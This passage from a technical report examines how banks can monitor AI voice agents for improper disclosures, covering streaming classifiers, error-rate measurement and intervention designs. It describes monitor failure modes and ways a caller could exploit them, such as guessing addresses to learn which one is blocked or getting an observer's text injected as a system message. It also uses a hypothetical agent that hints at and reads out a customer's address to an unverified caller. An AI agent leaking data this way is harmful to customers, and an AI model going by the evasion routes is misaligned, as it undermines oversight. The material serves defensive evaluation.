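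Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to overfitting, with the classifiers reacting to isolated keywords. Another possible cause is that the Streaming Content Monitor's training rewards predicting harm before it appears, so some early stops may be correct predictions. The comparison is also limited because the researchers chose replies in which the harmful passage was easy to locate, and compared the overall spread of stopping points, which can match even when individual verdicts are early or late. Even so, the finding means that "detected after 18 per cent of the reply" may partly reflect stopping too soon. The comparison did not include SentGuard, so whether it also tends to stop early is unknown.

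For a phone agent, a more useful measure would count words from the start of the disclosure. If the monitor flags the reply three words before "48", where the address begins, it is predicting the disclosure, and the operator should check whether it also stops harmless replies with the same opening. If it flags the reply two words after "48", the software must hold back at least two words to keep the address from the caller.

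### Judging the question instead of the answer

A streaming classifier can also score well by judging the user's request and ignoring the reply, because in most training collections harmful replies answer harmful requests and are harmful from the first word. This was true of 97.8 per cent of the harmful replies in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0.

Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 matched pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier correctly flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9 per cent of pairs. It flagged both replies in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent, so it usually treated the two the same despite their different content. On the harmful replies, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began. Its average F1 of 72.8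 on the standard benchmarks gave little indication of these failures.

To correct this, the researchers trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more replies, in which every safe reply had a harmful counterpart. About half of the harmful replies began with safe text. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the original and the copy, which raised the benchmark score to 83.6.

Averaging the two models weakened detection of harm that starts partway through a reply. In an earlier round of this work, the retrained copy alone scored 72.6 per cent on a measure of this, while the average scored 47.6. The average did better on the benchmarks, 81.0 against 76.3, so an operator who chose by benchmark score would have picked the model that was worse at catching a disclosure in the middle of a polite reply.

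A phone monitor could easily learn the same shortcut. Suppose a bank trains one on simulated calls in which callers who fail verification ask "Which address do you have?", and the agent always answers with the address. The monitor may learn to flag the question rather than the address. It would then also stop the correct answer, "I'm sorry, I can't read that out". The training calls should therefore include both answers to the same question.

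Adding only safe examples is risky too. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding closely matched harmful ones, false alarms halved but recall fell by 17 percentage points.

### What these designs would do on the lost-card call

These systems were trained and tested on harmful text, such as instructions for violence or crime. Yu and colleagues leave audio to future work. Three differences make the published scores a poor predictor of performance on phone calls.

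Harmful content is usually harmful whoever receives it, but whether a disclosure is improper depends on the session state, including whether the caller has been verified. None of the five systems takes a verification result as an input. SentGuard has a category for unauthorised disclosure of personal data, but if it receives only the caller's question and the reply, that text may be the same whether the caller is the real customer or an impostor. SentGuard's 90.5 per cent is a combined figure for all eight of its harm categories.

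Harmful replies also contain much more evidence for a detector than leaks of personal data do. In the dataset used for the Streaming Content Monitor, harmful replies run to hundreds of words, and about a third of those words are labelled harmful. A leaked address may take up only five words in an otherwise polite sentence.

A disclosure can be complete almost as soon as it begins. Once the agent has said the street name, cutting off the rest of an address prevents very little harm, unlike cutting off a long set of dangerous instructions after the first line, which prevents most of it.

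The table shows how each design would probably handle "The address we have is 48 Corbett Street" when the agent says it to the caller who failed verification. We inferred this from the designs, not from tests. We assume that the bank has adapted each system to its own rules and supplies the verification result, and we count each word as one token.

| Design | When it could give a verdict | Main problem |
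|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first flagged token | At "address" | It would also stop "The address we have is not something I can read out" |
| Wait for *k* flagged tokens | At "Corbett" or "Street" if *k* is 4, and never if *k* is 6 or more | The sentence has at most five nouns, verbs and adjectives |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | At "48" or "Corbett" | The caller hears part of the address unless the software holds back a few words |
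| SentGuard | After "Street", before releasing any of the sentence | The caller waits for the whole sentence |
| FreoStream | Some time after the first flag, when the second check finishes | The address may play in the meantime |
| NExT-Guard | Probably at "Corbett" or "Street" | The same features may respond when the agent repeats "12 Alder Road", which the caller supplied |

SentGuard's design suits this sentence best, because the software releases nothing until it has checked the complete address. It could do worse on the agent's earlier hint. If the agent says "The name matches, but the address doesn't", SentGuard splits the sentence at the comma. It would have to block "The name matches" before checking the second half, because otherwise the caller would already know that the name was right.

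None of the designs would catch the agent's failure to offer to freeze the card, because they detect harmful words and this fault is an omission. The state machine is still needed for that check.

A bank can probably catch the address itself by exact matching against the account lookup, without a trained streaming classifier. The software can hold back "48" until the next word shows whether the agent is starting the address or saying something else, such as "48 hours". This adds a delay of about one word and requires no prediction. A streaming classifier is more useful for hints and forbidden advice, which have no fixed wording to match. The bank would have to train it on pairs of calls based on its own procedures, including pairs in which the agent says the same words to a verified customer and to a stranger.

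## Measuring false alarms and misses

A bank that trains a monitor on its own procedures still has to measure the monitor's false-alarm and miss rates to know how far to trust it. Both rates are easy to misread.

### From checks to calls

A monitor that checks every sentence has many chances to raise a false alarm during one call. Suppose each check wrongly flags clean speech with probability *f*, and the errors are independent. A clean call with *n* checks then has at least one false alarm with probability

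1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 40 checks per call, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check means that 3.9 per cent of clean calls trigger at least one false alarm, and a rate of 1 per cent means that 33 per cent do. To keep that share to 1 per cent, the monitor must raise a false alarm on no more than about one check in 4,000.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a bad line or an unusual surname tends to cause several in the same call. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 9.1 per cent of checks on the tenth of calls with a noisy line, and 0.1 per cent on the rest. The average is still 1 per cent per check, but only about 13 per cent of calls with no real violation have a false alarm. Fewer customers are affected because the false alarms are concentrated in the noisy calls, nearly all of which have at least one and usually several.

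Clustered errors make it more likely that every check misses the same disclosure. If three checks cover a disclosure and each misses it 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases when their errors are independent. If all three use the same garbled transcript, the figure could be close to 20 per cent. An operator should therefore count errors per call instead of calculating them from a per-check rate.

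*INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) published transcripts of 50 real calls in which an AI agent rang American health insurers to verify patients' drug coverage, and tested how well language models could mark where each step of the call began and ended. The best model marked 73 per cent of steps correctly but got every step right in only 4 per cent of calls. Independent errors would produce the same result in a call with ten steps (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04).

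The same model also judged whether the agent had asked for each piece of information and received it. It was right on 93 per cent of steps and 96 per cent of calls. Each call got a single yes or no covering all its steps, so the model could be right about the call while flagging the wrong step. A test should therefore also check that the monitor flagged the correct fault.

### When violations are rare

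Suppose a bank's agent handles 100,000 calls and makes an improper disclosure in 500 of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean calls raises 2,440 alarms, of which only 18 per cent are real. The table shows how this share changes with the detection rate held at 90 per cent.

| Calls with a disclosure, per 100,000 | False-alarm rate, per clean call | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
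|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 500 | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 450 | 199 | 69% |

Catching all 500 disclosures would raise the share of alarms that are real from 18 to only 20 per cent, because the false alarms come from the 99,500 clean calls. Cutting the false-alarm rate would raise that share far more.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the agent. If the bank fixes most of the agent's faults and disclosures fall from 500 to 50, the share drops from 18 to 2 per cent, although the monitor hasn't changed. Operators should compare monitors by their false-alarm and miss rates. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, since a monitor that never flags anything is right on 99.5 per cent of calls.

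The effect also appears in real tests. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for leaks by text agents. The detector caught 82 per cent of leaking steps and flagged 5.5 per cent of steps in conversations where the agent refused to leak, yet only 24 per cent of the steps it flagged were leaks.

Both error rates depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. Advani's word classifier caught 72 per cent of false claims of success when it flagged 10 per cent of conversations, and 51 per cent when it flagged 5 per cent. A miss rate and a false-alarm rate together describe a monitor's performance only if they are measured at the same threshold.

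### Finding the misses

Staff who review alarms will find the false ones but not the misses, because a miss raises no alarm. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production guardrail for AI agents, warns that the share of replies blocked is not an error rate, and that measuring errors requires cases with known labels or independent review.

The quickest way to get known labels is to plant violations. The tester edits recorded calls, or scripts the agent, so that the agent discloses an address to an unverified caller, then counts how many cases the monitor flags. If the monitor misses none of *n* independent cases, its miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence (the exact bound is the value *m* for which (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05).

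| Result of the test | The miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| No misses in 50 cases | 5.8% |
| No misses in 300 cases | 1.0% |
| 3 misses in 300 cases | 2.6% |
| No misses in 3,000 cases | 0.1% |

The same limits apply to false alarms. Kahani and colleagues report none for C-Trace, but finding none in one agent's set of 50 clean dialogues would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent.

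The limits assume independent cases. If a tester makes 300 cases by rewording ten calls, they provide much weaker evidence than 300 separate calls would. Planted cases also cover only the faults the tester thought of. For example, a tester may plant many addresses but no hints.

In simulated calls, the agent makes its own mistakes, including some that nobody planned, but the simulated caller makes mistakes too. *VAmoS Part Deux* excluded 305 of its 4,200 calls because the caller did not follow its instructions, for example by skipping a request or hanging up while the agent was working.

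Simulated calls also tend to be easier to judge. Kulkarni and colleagues produced 1,000 synthetic transcripts to go with their 50 real ones. One model marked every step correctly in 15 per cent of the synthetic transcripts but in none of the real ones, which had more repeated phone menus and untidy handovers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets, so synthetic calls seem adequate for choosing between monitors but not for estimating how often a monitor will fail in use.

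Only a random review of unflagged calls can find unexpected misses in real traffic, and it takes a lot of listening. In the example above, the monitor leaves 97,560 calls unflagged, and 50 of them contain a disclosure. If staff review 1,000 unflagged calls at random, they have a 60 per cent chance of finding no disclosures. Even then, there could still be about 290 missed disclosures across all the unflagged calls. With 450 caught, that would be a miss rate of 39 per cent.

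The bank can learn more from the same effort by reviewing more of the calls where disclosures are likely. Suppose 45 of the 50 misses are among 3,000 unflagged calls in which the caller failed verification. A random 1,000 of those calls would contain about 15 misses, and the bank can multiply that count by three to estimate the group's total. It should still review a random sample of the other calls and estimate their misses separately.

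Reviewing the calls where the monitor had the lowest confidence is a poor substitute. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own monitor on the 50 insurance calls. Reviewing the 30 per cent of calls with the lowest confidence raised the share of faulty calls caught only from 84.7 to 87.4 per cent, because the monitor usually had high confidence when it missed a violation.

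### Detection before the caller hears the words

A test should report both how many disclosures the monitor detects and how many it detects before the caller hears them. Suppose a tester plants one address in each of 100 calls. The software stops 55 before the first word plays, flags 35 after that and misses 10. The miss rate is 10 per cent, but 45 callers heard at least part of an address.

The tester needs a recording from the caller's end of the line to measure what the caller hears, because queued audio can keep playing after the verdict. Streaming metrics that count tokens or sentences omit this delay. A verdict on a tool call is in time if it arrives before the software runs the tool, and a verdict on a required statement is in time if the agent can still make the statement.

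If the monitor blocks speech during the test, the disclosures it stops won't be in the recording of what the caller heard. A tester who used only that recording would count the disclosures that got through but not the ones the monitor stopped. The test therefore has to keep the agent's generated text or the blocked audio as well.

### What the test calls should contain

The calls should come over a real telephone connection, from people with a range of accents, and with background noise. Background speech may matter more than steady noise. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, fourteen voice agents together completed 39 per cent of calls with clean audio, 41 per cent with street noise and 9 per cent with a television on, and some replied to speech from the television. These results are for agents rather than monitors, but a monitor that reads the same transcript could also attribute the television's words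 to the caller.

Typed transcripts can hide other failures. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems on cases where the audio called for a protective step but the words suggested the routine action. The median system took the routine action in 38 per cent of these cases. The researchers separately scored clean cases, which needed no protective step, and the median system took one in 11 per cent of them.

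The clean calls in a test should include harmless lookalikes, because easy ones make the false-alarm rate look better than it is. For the Helen Marsh call, the lookalikes would include:

- the agent reading 48 Corbett Street to a verified Helen Marsh
- the agent repeating "12 Alder Road" to the unverified caller who supplied it
- a refusal that explains which details the bank needs without hinting at which one was wrong.

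A test made mostly of lookalikes will overstate false alarms in ordinary traffic, so the operator also needs a random sample of real calls.

*FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a system that works out whether a person, a voicemail greeting, a phone menu or another AI has answered an AI agent's outgoing call. Its voicemail detectors never mistook a person for a machine on a public set of recordings, but a random sample of 1,000 calls from the researchers' company revealed such errors. The researchers labelled the sample by hand, using half to fit one of the detectors and half to test the whole system. In the test half, the system wrongly labelled 7 of the 241 live people as automated (2.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 5.9 per cent), including three as voicemail.

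The system was right on 94 per cent of calls overall, but it recognised only 16 of the 35 AI systems that answered. An overall figure can hide the same problem in a disclosure monitor. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of 900 planted addresses and 60 per cent of 100 planted hints, its overall miss rate is 6.9 per cent, which doesn't describe its performance on either type. The operator should report results separately for each data type and each rule, with enough cases for each. To show a miss rate below about 1 per cent for each of six data types, the operator would need 1,800 planted cases in total, even if the monitor caught every one.

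Evaluators should also report results separately for rules that were not in the monitor's training data. On synthetic text conversations, the monitor built by Pitis and colleagues missed 5.6 per cent of violations when it had been trained on the relevant regulations. It missed 11.1 per cent on a test that added new regulations.

### Who labels the calls

LLM judges can label thousands of calls cheaply, but when violations are rare, a small labelling error can badly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose a judge labels the 100,000 calls in the earlier example. It finds all 500 disclosures but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of the clean calls, adding 995 false violations. The monitor correctly does not flag nearly all of these, but they are counted as misses, so its measured miss rate rises from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent.

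People should therefore check every call that the judge marks as a violation, and a random sample of the rest. The judge should also use a different language model from the monitor, because if both miss the same kind of hint, the test will count the call as clean and won't record the monitor's miss.

LLM judges seem fairly reliable on narrow questions. *VAmoS Part Deux* gave an LLM judge explicit checks, such as whether the agent had stated a particular amount, and compared its answers with those of a program that made the same checks by fixed rules. The two agreed on 99.1 per cent of 744 checks, including 95 of the 97 on whether the agent had spoken protected data before verification. With broader written criteria, the judge had agreed with the program on 76 of 88 calls. With the explicit checks, it agreed on 85, although it also received different evidence.

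Agreement does not establish accuracy, though. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements between the program and two LLM judges, they found that the judge was right in seven cases and the program in eight. They also examined 116 verdicts from the main test that they suspected were wrong, and found 43 calls wrongly failed and one wrongly passed. Because they chose suspicious cases, these counts do not give an overall error rate. But when violations are rare, wrongly failed calls inflate a monitor's measured miss rate.

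A monitor can also learn the errors in its training labels. Pitis and colleagues trained monitors on labels made by language models. To audit those labels, three of the researchers labelled 75 of the examples without seeing the models' labels. One model's labels matched the human majority 74 per cent of the time, while a panel of judges from different model families matched it 88 per cent of the time. The audit confirmed nine errors in the single model's labels, and a monitor trained on those labels repeated all nine.

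Annotators need clear instructions to label consistently. On another 75 examples, pairs of the same annotators agreed only 65 to 73 per cent of the time on whether a rule was satisfied, violated or inapplicable. Telling them when each rule applied resolved most of the disagreements. For the insurance calls, two trained annotators followed detailed definitions of each step and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.95.

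Annotators should also decide for themselves whether the caller passed verification. The verification tool in *VAmoS Part Deux* accepted names that sounded alike, and 1,027 calls passed only because of this. If annotators copy the tool's result, they will label a disclosure to a wrongly verified caller as clean.

An operator can also use an imperfect judge or monitor to estimate how often violations occur, and then correct for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula from medical screening. Applied to violations, it is:

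true violation rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the monitor in the example, this gives (2.44% − 2%) / (1 − 10% − 2%) = 0.5%, which is the true rate. The raw share of flagged calls, 2.44%, is almost five times as high.

The correction is unreliable when violations are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the bank got its 2 per cent false-alarm rate from 1,000 human-labelled clean calls, the true rate could be from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. The corrected violation rate could then be from zero to 1.3 per cent. The formula is more useful for common faults, such as a step the agent often skips.

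### Retesting after a model change

A judge's error rates can change when the model it judges changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judge marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its score for 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse.

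Exam answers are very different from phone calls, but a monitor could have the same problem when an operator replaces the agent's language model, because the new model may phrase refusals and hints differently. The operator should label new calls and retest the monitor after changing the agent's model, the speech recogniser, the rules or the monitor itself.

Hamming recommends turning every confirmed miss into a test that runs before each update. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning, but the pass rate is a poor guide to how many new violations the monitor would miss, because its developers have already seen those cases and worked on them.

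### Published error rates on real AI calls

No published test appears to give both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of a disclosure or script monitor running live on AI phone calls. The closest is by Pitis and colleagues, who ran their monitor, VFM-4B, on transcripts of the 50 insurance calls after they had ended. It made 417 checks on whether the agent had, for example, greeted the other person or asked for a reference number, and 79 of these were violations.

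| | VFM-4B | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 86% |
| Flags that were real | 82% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, per clean check (calculated from the other figures) | About 4% | 13% |

VFM-4B's results look respectable mainly because violations were so common in these calls. If only one check in 1,000 involved a violation, about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. Pitis and colleagues conclude that VFM-4B is not reliable enough to enforce rules on its own.

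The test also provides little evidence about improper disclosures, because the checks mostly concerned skipped steps and the people on the line were insurance staff, not customers. Kulkarni and colleagues had picked the 50 calls from more than 20,000 to cover a range of outcomes, so the calls are not a random sample. VFM-4B can check 1,000 rules against a long transcript in 1.8 seconds, so it is probably fast enough for live use, but this test did not run it during a call.

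Vendors publish figures that sound more impressive but are harder to use. Modulate's *Voice AI Monitoring & Guardrails* claims that the company's product monitors 100 per cent of calls and flags violations in under five seconds, but gives no false-alarm rate, miss rate or test method. A product can monitor every call and still miss violations, and an agent can read out an address within five seconds.

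Hamming draws on more than four million calls and sets targets for the agent, such as delivering 99 per cent of required disclosures. These targets are not measured error rates for a monitor, and a monitor that overlooks omitted disclosures would make them easier to reach.

*FEND* also comes from a vendor, Observe.AI, but it explains how the researchers chose and labelled the calls and gives the number of each type of error, so readers can work out the confidence limits. A bank can ask any vendor for the same information, and can test the product on a few hundred planted disclosures of its own before buying it.

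## What the monitor can do when it detects a violation

A monitor's verdict has no effect until the software acts on it. The table lists nine possible actions, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Action | When it must happen | What the caller hears | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the verdict | At any time | No change | The violation goes ahead |
| Alert a supervisor | While the supervisor can still prevent something | No change until the supervisor acts | The supervisor reads the alert too late |
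| Correct the agent's instructions | Before the agent starts its next reply | The faulty sentence, then better replies | The agent ignores the correction |
| Mask or rewrite the words | Before synthesis | An altered sentence | A hint may contain nothing to mask |
| Substitute a fixed line | Before playback | A refusal, perhaps after a short wait | The substitution itself gives something away |
| Cut off speech | Before the sensitive words play | A sentence that stops partway | Queued audio keeps playing |
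| Block a tool call | Before the software runs the tool | A pause, then an explanation | The agent has already said that the action is done |
| Transfer to a person | While the caller is still on the line | Ringing or hold music, then a person | Nobody is free, or the person trusts the caller too readily |
| End the call | Before the next disclosure | A dead line | A genuine customer gets no help |

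### Recording the verdict and alerting a supervisor

*Guardrails 2.0*, an announcement from the voice-agent platform vendor ElevenLabs, describes a log of which check fired and what the software did next. Such a log is itself sensitive, because the record of a disclosed address contains the address. ElevenLabs can redact transcripts and recordings after a call, putting placeholders in the text and bleeps in the audio. But if the same placeholder replaces both "48 Corbett Street" and "12 Alder Road", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent disclosed an address or harmlessly repeated one. The monitor should therefore note, before redaction, that the words matched the customer's record.

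Alerts depend on how quickly a person can respond. ElevenLabs' *Real-time monitoring* describes a live feed that lets a supervisor or an automated system end a call, transfer it or add information to the agent's context. Human takeover works only in text chats, not on phone calls. The feed carries no audio, and its events may arrive out of order, so a supervisor could see the address before seeing that verification had failed. Speechify's *Live operations APIs for monitoring and intervention* describes a product that lets a person step in and speak, with separate permissions for listening, taking over and ending the call. With either product, the supervisor will nearly always be too late to stop the disclosure that triggered the alert, because "48 Corbett Street" takes about a second to say.

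### Correcting the agent's next reply

Software can send corrections faster than a supervisor can. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes an observer, a second language model that reads the conversation in parallel and adds instructions to the agent's context. The example is a support line for a ride-sharing company:

1. Each time the caller finishes a turn, the software adds the words to a transcript and sends the last ten caller turns to the observer.
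2. The observer returns true or false for each of five problems, such as threats or attempted fraud, with a short explanation.
3. If one is true, the software adds a prepared instruction to the agent's context. For suspected fraud, it tells the agent to keep collecting information and not to accuse the caller.
4. The agent reads the instruction before its next reply. Its own prompt tells it to act on such alerts first.

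The conversation doesn't wait for the observer, so a developer can use a slower, more capable model for that role. LiveKit's example uses GPT-4.1 as the observer and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. But the agent is already replying while the observer works, so a correction can affect only later turns. In the Helen Marsh call, it would come too late to stop the agent from saying "the name matches, but the address doesn't". It could still stop the agent from reading out the address if it arrived before the agent began that answer.

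The published code would miss both disclosures because it reads only the caller's turns. LiveKit says that the agent's replies don't need policy monitoring, which may suit a phone line where the main concern is threats and fraud, but not one where it is leaks. Adding the agent's turns is a small change. The developer would also have to let the code send the same type of correction more than once per call, since an agent that disclosed an address early on might disclose a phone number later. A smaller fault is that if no agent is active when the correction is ready, the code logs a warning but still marks the correction as sent, so it never tries again.

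The observer's explanation also poses a risk because the software adds it to the agent's context as a system message, which the model normally treats as more authoritative than the caller's words. A caller who got the observer to repeat an instruction could therefore give that instruction more weight. Sending only the prepared text would avoid this. LiveKit reports no test of how often agents follow the corrections.

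### Changing the words before the caller hears them

Masking removes the sensitive words and leaves the rest of the sentence. LiveKit's *Simple Content Filter* replaces any piece of text that contains a listed term with "CONTENT FILTERED", and the synthesiser then reads that phrase to the caller. A natural phrase such as "the address on file" would sound better. Masking suits card numbers and addresses, but it can't fix "the name matches, but the address doesn't", because the whole sentence is the disclosure.

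The effect of a change also depends on where the software makes it. LiveKit's *LLM Output Replacement* explains that changing the language model's output alters both the speech and the conversation history, while a later text transformation alters only the speech. In the second case, the history will show that the agent gave the address. If the caller then says "Sorry, I didn't catch that", the agent may repeat the address, and the software will have to mask it again.

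Replacing the whole reply with a fixed line deals with hints too, but the replacement can itself give information away. Suppose an unverified caller asks the agent to repeat a series of guessed addresses, and the monitor blocks any reply containing the address on the customer's record. The agent repeats "12 Alder Road" and "9 Mill Lane", but the monitor blocks "48 Corbett Street", so the caller learns which guess was right. A mask or a dropped call would reveal the same thing. To prevent this, the software has to treat every address the same way after verification fails, whether or not it matches the record.

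### Cutting off speech

If the agent has already started speaking, the software has to interrupt it. The platform usually handles much of this automatically when a caller talks over the agent. When a monitor interrupts, there is no caller speech to trigger that process, so the application has to start it. For example, the monitor's verdict might arrive about 1.7 seconds into a sentence, when the caller has heard "The address we have is 48".

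1. Stop generation. The application cancels the reply so that the model produces no more audio.
2. Discard the queued audio. The application stops its own playback and clears any audio waiting at the telephone provider. 46elks' *Using interrupt to clear buffered audio* describes a phone service's command that clears the queue and ignores any further audio until the application announces that it is sending again.
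3. Correct the history. The application tells the model's server to cut the reply at 1.7 seconds, so that the conversation contains only what the caller heard.
4. Speak a replacement, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that until I've verified you."

For the last step, OpenAI shows how to request a reply that says an exact line and ignores all earlier context, so the model has no customer record to draw on.

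| Step left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Stop generation | The model sends "Corbett Street" after the application has cleared the queue |
| Discard queued audio | "Corbett Street" plays from the queue |
| Correct the history | The agent carries on as if it had given the whole address |
| Speak a replacement | The caller hears silence and asks again, and the agent may answer with the address |

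Developers have reported the queue problem. In *Interrupt realtime audio with text message*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several people tried to stop the model without speaking to it. One cancelled the reply, but the audio played to the end. Another turned the volume down, and the unfinished speech resumed when they turned it back up. A monitor that muted the agent at "48" and unmuted it for the apology could let the caller hear "Corbett Street" before the apology. As a workaround, one developer played a recording of "hold on" into the model's input, which made the server react as if the user had interrupted. The same developer later found that a command to clear the output audio worked if the application cancelled the active reply first.

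Négrier's *Interrupting the OpenAI RealTime API* illustrates the history problem with a bot telling Cinderella. The user interrupts after the opening words and asks the bot to repeat its last sentence, and the bot replies that they lived happily ever after. The model had already generated the whole story and had no information about how little the user had heard.

The correction can also be inaccurate. In another forum thread, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer asked the model for three facts and interrupted it just after "First". The model resumed with the third fact, although the application had sent the command to shorten the history. These are individual reports about older models, and the developer who started the thread said the problem later became smaller.

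According to a reply in *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, LiveKit estimates how much the caller has heard and can be off by a word or two. Even that small an error matters for a disclosure, because in this sentence two words are the difference between "48" and the whole address. On phone calls, OpenAI recommends tracking actual playback instead of assuming that the caller has heard everything generated. Some speech synthesisers help with this. If an application interrupts Deepgram's synthesiser and supplies the playback position, the synthesiser returns the words the caller heard and the words that remained.

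The history should keep the "48" if the caller heard it, so that the number doesn't later count as something she already knew. Cutting the reply leaves the account lookup in the history. OpenAI notes that its JavaScript kit cannot edit tool calls afterwards, so the address probably remains available to the model and the monitor has to keep checking.

### Blocking a tool call

Blocking a tool call can prevent harm without interrupting the conversation, because the caller hears only what the agent says next. In Uniphore's design, the software returns an error message and prompts the model to try again. After a set number of failures, it passes the call to a person. Uniphore recommends a descriptive error message to guide the model, but on a lost-card call, a message such as "replacement refused, address does not match" gives the agent information it must not reveal to the caller. "Not permitted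 for this caller" is a safer message.

OpenAI's kit also lets an application reject a function tool for the rest of the session. This would stop an unverified caller from getting a new card by asking repeatedly, but it would also refuse a genuine customer who passed verification on the second attempt. Deciding on each request separately works better in that case.

Blocking an action can make what the agent tells the caller false. If the agent says "I've ordered your new card" while the software rejects the order, the caller will wait for a card that never comes. The monitor has to make the agent correct the statement.

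In LiveKit's cascades, speech from the caller can also cancel a tool call that is already running. LiveKit therefore advises developers to disable interruptions during irreversible actions such as database writes. Otherwise, a customer who says "hello?" during a pause could stop the agent from freezing her stolen card.

### Transferring or ending the call

A transfer takes the conversation away from the AI agent, but it doesn't undo a disclosure. Riley's bank accepts an address as part of verification. If the AI agent reads out 48 Corbett Street and then transfers the caller, she can give that address to the human agent and pass. The transfer therefore has to include a warning that verification failed and a note of what the caller heard. Ending the call doesn't solve this either, because she can call back and give the right address in a new session. After either action, the bank should mark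 the account so that the disclosed detail no longer counts as proof of identity.

The monitor can transfer a call more reliably with a direct command than by instructing the agent to transfer it, because an agent that has just broken a rule may not follow the instruction.

### What ElevenLabs and two other platforms offer

ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, documentation for a feature that was in alpha in June 2026, describes a setting for each developer-written rule that determines whether the agent waits for the check before speaking. In blocking mode, the agent waits, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Streaming mode adds no delay, but the caller may hear the start of a reply that breaks the rule, often less than half a second of it.

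The other setting determines what the software does when a reply breaks the rule. By default, the software ends the call. It can instead remove the reply, give the model feedback written by the developer and generate a new reply. It retries up to three times and ends the call if every attempt breaks the rule. The developer can use the feedback to tell the model to refuse, correct itself, or transfer the caller to another agent or a person.

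Retries work only in blocking mode, but ElevenLabs recommends streaming mode for voice, so a developer who follows that recommendation can only end the call. One of the suggested feedback messages also quotes the blocked reply to the model. That helps to correct a clumsy sentence, but it would repeat "48 Corbett Street" to an agent that has just tried to disclose it.

ElevenLabs' *Keep agents on-brand and compliant at scale*, a promotional page from August 2026, lists a preset message and escalation to a person as separate options, but in the June documentation both depend on retry feedback. The product may have changed in between, so a developer should test the options on a live phone call.

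Two other platforms take a gentler approach:

| Platform | When a check fires | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, streaming | End the call | No added delay, but the caller may hear the opening |
| ElevenLabs, blocking | End the call, or retry up to three times | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, plus the time for any retries |
| Google Cloud | Say an exact line, hand over to another agent, or generate a new response | No figure given |
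| Retell AI | Replace the reply with a placeholder message and continue | About 0.05 seconds |

Google Cloud's *Guardrails* also describes supervisor agents that check for a missing tool call, or for generated audio that doesn't match the generated text. The mismatch check is useful because most monitors check only the text. Developers can make the voice agent wait for the supervisor's assessment or let it continue without waiting.

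Retell AI's *Guardrails* describes the simplest design, which never ends or transfers a call. It checks the agent's speech against nine categories, including gambling and regulated professional advice but not personal data, so an operator would need a different check to detect disclosed addresses.

### How callers experience an intervention

These vendors' pages give delays but don't report how callers react to them. A delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds is small compared with the usual wait in the freight tests, so most callers probably wouldn't notice it. Retries can add much longer delays. If generating a reply takes one second and checking it takes 0.35, one faulty reply and three failed retries produce 5.4 seconds of silence before the line goes dead. Templeton and colleagues found that gaps longer than two seconds were more awkward between strangers than between friends.

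The agent can say "One moment, please" to fill the delay during a retry, but that doesn't help a caller whose call then ends without explanation. Operators can use their own records to measure how interventions affect callers, by counting how many hang up soon after one and how many call back the same day. They need to compare these with similar calls that had no intervention, because a caller who has failed verification is more likely to hang up anyway.

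### The lost-card call with three different responses

The table compares three ways the monitor could respond if it detects the first fault in the Helen Marsh call, when the agent says that the name matches and the address doesn't. It assumes that if the software substitutes fixed lines, it checks each reply before playback, and that if the software ends the call, the caller hears up to half a second of speech first.

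| | Correct the instructions | Substitute a fixed line | End the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint about the name and address | The caller hears all of it | The caller hears a refusal and the bank's published number | The caller hears "The name" at most |
| The address on file | The agent withholds it if the correction arrives in time and the agent follows it | The software replaces it with the same refusal | The caller never gets to ask |
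| The replacement order | The agent refuses only if the correction also forbids changes to the account | The order goes through unless the monitor also blocks the tool call | The agent never places it |
| If the caller really is Helen Marsh | She can ask the agent what to do next | She knows which number to ring | She doesn't know why the line went dead |

The lost card stays active in all three versions, because the bank's rules forbid changes for an unverified caller. Ending the call is therefore risky for a genuine customer, since someone may be using the card while she works out what happened. The fixed line at least tells her where to go next. Combining it with a block on the replacement order would stop all three faults in this call.

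## Choosing between intervening and logging

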